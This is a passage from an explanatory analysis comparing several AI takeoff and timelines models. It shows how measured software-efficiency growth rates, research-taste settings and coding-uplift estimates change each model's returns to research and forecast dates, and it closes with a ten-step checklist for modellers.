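Davidson and Houlden had started from efficiency trends, and the December post gives three objections to that approach. First, those trends mostly measure the fall in compute needed to reach the same performance, so Forethought has to adjust them upwards to account for better performance at the same compute. Second, Forethought expresses everything in parallel workers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland find a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. Third, they think that if a software intelligence explosion happens, better taste will be its main cause. They also say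 that a model with separate equations for compute, coding and taste already contains most of the corrections that Forethought made by hand.

On Forethought's side, research inputs and the pace of software progress are things people can observe. Forethought derives r from the two and then corrects for compute bottlenecks and smarter AI, which keeps the judgement visible in a few factors. Its measure also covers everything that software improves, including the number and speed of AI researchers. Converting both models to the effect of one doubling of training efficiency makes the difference easier to see:

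| Effect of one doubling of training efficiency | Forethought | AI Futures Model, taste alone |
|---|---|---|
| More productive AI researchers | pace × 1.52 | pace × 1.19 |
| Ideas are harder to find | pace × 0.71 | pace × 0.80 |
| Net effect on the pace of progress | 7% faster | 5% slower |
| r | 1.2 | 0.79 |

Ideas get harder to find more slowly in the AI Futures Model than in Forethought's, but its r is still lower because better taste raises productivity by much less than all of Forethought's sources of improvement combined. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and the rest is a difference in accounting, since the full AI Futures Model adds the benefit of more and faster AI coders elsewhere. Even with its focus on taste, the model still relies on efficiency data because β depends on the software growth rate.

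One commenter argued that taste isn't a general ability, because researchers acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out and it loses value as new problems resemble the old ones less. On this view, m depends on how many experiments AI can run and how much it learns from each. The taste-only calculation holds the number of experiments fixed while taste keeps rising, so it would be too optimistic unless AI also becomes better at learning from few examples.

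Kwa questioned the extrapolation beyond human ability. It implies that if three standard deviations make ideas 3.7 times as valuable, nine make them 50 times as valuable, and he had no idea whether that was true. The modellers pointed to a survey of 12 people, which suggested that each standard deviation is worth about the same throughout the human range. They also said the full model limits taste, so gains eventually shrink. The survey was small and asked only about humans, so it is weak evidence about superhuman AI, as the modellers accept.

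Kwa found the number of settings overwhelming, since a reader has to trust whoever chose the values. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the project's website now starts with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's. A reader who takes a value from the site should therefore check whose it is.

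### The updates of April and August 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was a switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the series with the 89-day doubling time since 2024. The switch changes how much effective compute an AC appears to need, but not the research equation.

The August update changed more. It added two other ways of setting the requirement for an AC, and its authors now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no effect. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC:

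(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months

The endpoint matters less than it did with time horizons. Raising it to 32, the full model's median, adds only about three and a half months. Changing the starting point has a larger effect, since the same calculation gives 33 months if uplift today is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

Evidence on today's uplift covers that whole range. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo corrects this to 3.5 months because the latest model in the comparison was unusually good, then lengthens it to 5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surveys aren't quite comparable,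 since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

Kwa (2026) tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the added lines are as valuable as the old ones, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. In the AI Futures Model's equations, eight times the coding labour would count as 2.8 times as much after the penalty for parallel work, and with equal weights it would raise research effort about 1.6-fold. Even 1.6 is probably too high, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

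In the full model, the uplift method reverses one step of the calibration. The time-horizon method first sets the effective compute at which AI can do all coding, then makes the curve for coding tasks pass through that point. With the uplift method, the modeller enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the curve then gives the effective compute at which an AC arrives. This largely avoids the argument about infinite horizons.

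The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, and the modellers extrapolate to the revenue they would expect when an AC arrives. They assume growth will slow to between 5× and 7× a year. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because the same people chose the inputs and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The modellers also acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

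Some of the August changes affect the software level more directly. One corrects the earlier version's assumption that today's progress was no faster than people alone would have achieved, which becomes less accurate as AI tools improve. Suppose AI already makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. With Lifland's 2025 rates, effective compute is then growing 28% faster than in the human-only simulation, so each doubling of the time horizon has taken 28% more effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Using the lower, human-only figure in a projection that includes AI's help would put the arrival of an AC too early.

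The August version of the model also simulates the leading company's training runs, so an algorithmic improvement raises effective compute only once the company has trained a model with it. In the December version, the increase was immediate, as if the company could retrain its best model instantly. The change makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

The settings for taste moved in the opposite direction. Lifland raised his for how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. His reason was a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, its preliminary results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. Scaling the December value of m in proportion, and leaving β at 0.315, gives these values of r for taste alone:

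| Settings | Speed of taste improvement | Top researcher relative to median | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 1.19 |

If all three use a similar β, Lifland's median is still below the threshold and his two co-authors' medians are above it. Kokotajlo's median is almost the same as Forethought's 1.2, although he based his estimate on taste and Forethought based its estimate on efficiency. AI Futures Project published another timelines update in November 2026, so the August settings may not be its latest.

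## One measured rate entered in each model

Depending on the takeoff model, a measured efficiency gain sets the returns to research (r), a scaling constant or a starting doubling time. The table lists what a modeller needs to know about each model before entering a rate.

| Model | Unit of S | Research input | Compute that S multiplies | Post-training gains | Stated present rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
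| Full Takeoff Model | Training compute with 2020 algorithms | Money spent on researchers | Training and runtime | Part of S, but missing from the data behind the rate | 31% a year after "wake-up" (1.4×) |
| *GATE* | Effective operations per physical operation, 2025 = 1 | Money | Training and runtime | Missing from the rate; a separate term covers longer thinking | 70% a year (2×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon model | Training compute | Experiment compute | Training | Included | 127% a year (3.5×) |
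| Forethought's simulation | Parallel copies of the AI | AI labour and a fixed stock of experiment compute | Runtime, with better capability converted into copies | Included | Doubling every 3 months (16×) |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | No software level | Years of human-only work | None | Included in the milestones | None |
| AI Futures Model | Training compute with today's process | Coding labour, experiment compute and research taste | Training, with a separate exponent for AI coders | Included | 6.3× (Lifland's 2025 estimate; the model's setting may differ) |

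The rates in the last column run from 1.4× to 16× a year, but Forethought's 16× counts copies. Its rate for training efficiency is 4×, which narrows the range to 1.4× to 6.3×. Much of the remaining gap comes from the data, since Davidson started from image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and Lifland from recent language models. Entering the same rate in every model removes that gap too, leaving only the differences between the models. This comparison excludes the AI 2027 forecast because it has no software level to which a rate could be applied.

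### Three times a year

A gain of 3× a year is a doubling every 7.6 months, or continuous growth of 110% a year. Studies of language-model pretraining find similar rates.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the rate is the numerator of r. With Davidson's 20% growth in research input, r is 110/20, or 5.5, which is above the range of 0.8 to 5 he used in his simulations. With the 36% growth recorded for language research, the matching field, r is about 3. Davidson's halving would reduce these values to 2.7 and 1.5.

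Whether to keep Davidson's halving depends on a judgement about how well progress in one field predicts progress in another. Another forecasting tool, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, makes that judgement a separate parameter. It starts from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for computer vision, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775, and multiplies this by a "domain transfer multiplier". Davidson's halving amounts to a fixed multiplier of ½, whereas Epoch's model uses a probability distribution based on an internal poll, so its result reflects uncertainty about the transfer.

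The rate also lowers Davidson's estimate of how much work a doubling takes. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 20,000 good software researchers and a doubling every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. At 3× a year, a doubling would take the same staff about 12,600 researcher-years. Davidson expects the requirement to be about 100 times higher by the time of AGI, so his estimate for that point would fall from 4 million researcher-years to 1.3 million.

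In GATE, the rate has no effect on r. It only sets the scaling constant θ, through the formula

θ = g × S^β × I^(−λ)

where g is the present growth rate of software. S starts at 1, and with the default spending of $5 billion a year and λ of 0.14 the formula reduces to θ = 0.0439 × g. The default of 70% gives 0.031, and 110% gives 0.048. The returns to money stay at 0.44, because Epoch AI took them from other evidence.

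This makes GATE's software progress fast at first but hard to sustain. At an r of 0.44, and ignoring the ceiling, research spending would have to grow about 12-fold a year to keep software improving 3× a year. If 3× had been the steady result of past spending, that spending would also have had to grow about 12-fold a year, far above any estimate of research input growth in the literature. A user who enters the higher rate and keeps the default r therefore assumes that current progress is well above its sustainable pace.

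GATE also applies the efficiency gain to every chip already installed, whereas better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. By default, the model loses 30% of its compute each year to wear and obsolescence. If nobody bought new chips, effective compute would still grow by 110 − 30 = 80% a year, compared with 40% at the default rate.

In the AI Futures Model, the growth rate of software helps determine β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. The rough reconstruction with equal weights on labour and compute gives β as 0.59/1.10, or 0.54, compared with 0.32 on Lifland's estimate.

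With a β of 0.54 and Lifland's December value for how fast AI's research taste improves (m = 0.248), r for taste alone falls from 0.79 to 0.46. But if m is estimated from AI's improvement over the years, it should change too. A lower software rate means that effective compute grew less over those years, so each doubling brought more improvement in taste. With training compute growing 4.5× a year, m rises to about 0.32 and r to 0.59, which is still below the threshold of 1.

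Forethought's chain starts from training efficiency in pretraining alone, which is what a 3× rate measures. Two steps follow:

1. Divide by 1.45 for post-training: 7.6 months becomes 5.2.
2. Divide by 2, because a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies: 5.2 months becomes 2.6.

The result is close to the three months that Davidson and Houlden use, so it gives little reason to change the model's starting pace.

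A new rate should also change Forethought's r, which began as an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. OpenAI's staff grew at about 85% a year, and dividing 110% by 85% gives a starting value of 1.3 for language models. Applying Forethought's five corrections, with the last taken as a 30% loss, lowers this to 1.1. That is close to the published 1.2, though the corrections for vision may not fit language models.

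### Six times a year

A gain of 6× a year is a doubling every 4.6 months, or a continuous growth rate of 179% a year. This rate comes from the benchmark scores of finished models, so it already includes gains from post-training.

| Model | Parameter | Published | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, input growing 20% | r before halving | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| | r after halving | 1.25 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
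| Full Takeoff Model, input growing 36% | r before halving | | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| | r after halving | | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Experiment compute as sole input, growing 130% | r | | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| GATE | θ | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| | r for money | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Forethought's simulation | Doubling time of S | 3 months | 2.6 months | 2.3 months |
| | r, from staff growth of 85% | 1.2 (from vision) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
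| AI Futures Model (reconstruction) | β | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| | r for taste alone | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The 9.0 for the Full Takeoff Model is mostly an artefact of dividing the progress of recent language models, including their post-training, by the growth of computer-vision research between 2012 and 2020. Dividing by the recent growth of OpenAI's staff gives 2.1. The 5.0 uses research growth from the right field, but still over the wrong years.

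A modeller has to drop the post-training step from Forethought's chain. Halving 4.6 months then gives a doubling time of 2.3 months. Applying the 1.45 anyway cuts that to 1.6 months, so S grows about 180× a year instead of 36×. The same mistake raises r from 1.2 to 1.8. A starting pace that is too fast only shortens every doubling by the same proportion, but a higher r also makes the later doublings speed up more.

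With post-training counted once, the two measurements nearly agree. Multiplying the logarithmic growth rate by 1.45 raises 3× to 4.9× a year, which closes most of the gap between 3× and 6× when both rates describe finished models.

GATE can also double-count gains from longer thinking, because it has a separate term for runtime compute. In an example from *GATE*, 100 times the usual runtime compute substitutes for ten times the training compute, so a training run of 10^30 operations gives the capability of one of 10^31. Part of the 6× rate comes from reasoning models thinking longer, so entering that rate without reducing the runtime term counts the same gain in both S and runtime. A pretraining rate suits GATE better, though it leaves out what reasoning models gained from training.

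Entering 6× in the AI Futures Model changes very little because the rate is so close to Lifland's own estimate. Of the models compared, this one's definition of S also fits the rate best, since both cover everything that makes a finished model better. The December post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, says that the model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Entering a rate for algorithms alone, with gains from better data removed, would therefore leave data out altogether.

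### Why a catch-up rate does not belong in any of them

MIRI's estimates of 16× and 60× a year include the gains that developers behind the frontier make by learning from better models, and a developer at the frontier has no better models to learn from.

These rates are the wrong kind of input, but the formulas produce results from them with no sign of error. In the Full Takeoff Model, the rates give r values of 14 and 20 before halving. In Forethought's chain, without the post-training step, they give doubling times of 1.5 months and one month.

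MIRI's lower figure, 16× a year, is especially easy to misuse because Forethought also has software improving 16× a year, but in a different unit. Forethought's figure is measured in copies, and in that unit MIRI's would be 256× a year.

Discounting the rate would not correct it, because no study has measured what share of the catch-up gain extends the frontier. Neither 16× nor 60× is a safe upper limit, because the frontier gain can exceed the catch-up gain.

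### What conversion removes and what it leaves

Some of the disagreement between the models comes only from different units. The Full Takeoff Model sets S to 1 in 2020, while GATE sets it to 1 in 2025. If software improves 3× a year, S would be 243 at the start of 2025 on the Full Takeoff Model's scale. Growth rates and r are the same on both scales, and only the scaling constant θ needs adjusting.

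Software can also be measured in copies, as long as the threshold is adjusted to match. Forethought's r of 1.2 becomes 0.6 if S means training efficiency. The threshold for accelerating progress also falls, from 1 to ½, because each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, so 0.6 still means that progress accelerates. Comparing 0.6 with Davidson's 1.25 would be a mistake without also comparing their thresholds, ½ and 1.

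But the factor of two behind that conversion is an empirical claim about how much better research becomes when the researchers are more capable. A modeller who thinks the factor is 1.5 will still disagree with Forethought after converting every number to the same unit.

The choice of research input causes a larger disagreement. If efficiency improves 3× a year, r is 5.5 with Davidson's spending on vision researchers, 1.3 with OpenAI's staff and 0.85 with experiment compute. All three fit past progress, and no conversion factor can show which input produced it.

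GATE's use of money is also partly a choice of units, but it rests on the substantive assumption that money buys AI labour on the same terms as human labour.

Another disagreement is over which compute S multiplies. If new software reduces parameters and data by the same factor, a training efficiency gain of 3× a year cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability by only 1.7× a year (the square root of 3). GATE and the Full Takeoff Model would still cut it by 3×, and changing units would not correct the difference.

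Finally, a fast rate is evidence of different things in different models. In Davidson's method and Forethought's, it is evidence of high returns to research. In the AI Futures Model, it is evidence that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly, which amounts to much the same thing. In GATE, it is evidence only about today's pace. Doubling the measured continuous rate therefore doubles r in the Full Takeoff Model but does not change r in GATE. A better measurement of efficiency would narrow the first two models' parameters much more than GATE's.

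### Checks before entering a rate

1. **Convert to a continuous rate.** Growth of 3× a year is 110%, not the 200% that an annual percentage would suggest. Entering 200% in GATE's formula gives a θ of 0.088, which is higher than the correct value for 6×.

2. **Find out what the study held fixed, and whether followers could copy.** In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland warns that distillation may have inflated his figures for Alibaba's Qwen models. He found no mention of it in the documents for the generations he used, and left out Qwen 3, where the developers do mention it. Silence in a technical report is weak evidence that nobody distilled.

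3. **Look at the length of the record.** Lifland converted one Qwen gain from seven months to a year, which means raising it to the power 12/7. An error of 1.5× in the original comparison becomes an error of 2× in the yearly rate.

4. **Count post-training once.** Check the study first and then the model, including any separate term for longer thinking. If the rate covers finished models, the research input should also include the people who work on post-training.

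5. **Match the field and the years of the two growth rates in r.** A rate for language models needs the growth of language-model research over the same period. If the input grew much more slowly before that period, use cumulative input, or the estimate of r will come out too low.

6. **Decide how far the rate transfers, and apply the discount once.** A modeller who replaces ImageNet data with language-model data has already removed part of Davidson's reason for halving. The part about training something unprecedented remains.

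7. **Write down an assumption about running costs.** If the model has one software level for training and runtime compute, state that the whole training gain reaches running costs. Then try the model with half of it.

8. **Ask whether the gain would continue on a fixed stock of chips.** Forethought's correction of 9/16 for hardware scale applies to r but not to the starting pace. Applying it to both would lengthen the 2.6 months from the 3× rate to 4.6.

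9. **Enter the interval as well as the central value.** Epoch AI's interval for computer vision, divided by Davidson's 20% input growth, gives an r anywhere from 2.8 to 8.9 before any discount. Uncertainty about the input widens that further.

10. **Change the inputs slightly and run the model again.** Epoch AI warns that GATE's solver becomes unreliable for some parameter values, and suggests this test when a result looks strange. If a θ of 0.048 and a θ of 0.049 lead to very different outcomes, the fault probably lies in the solver.
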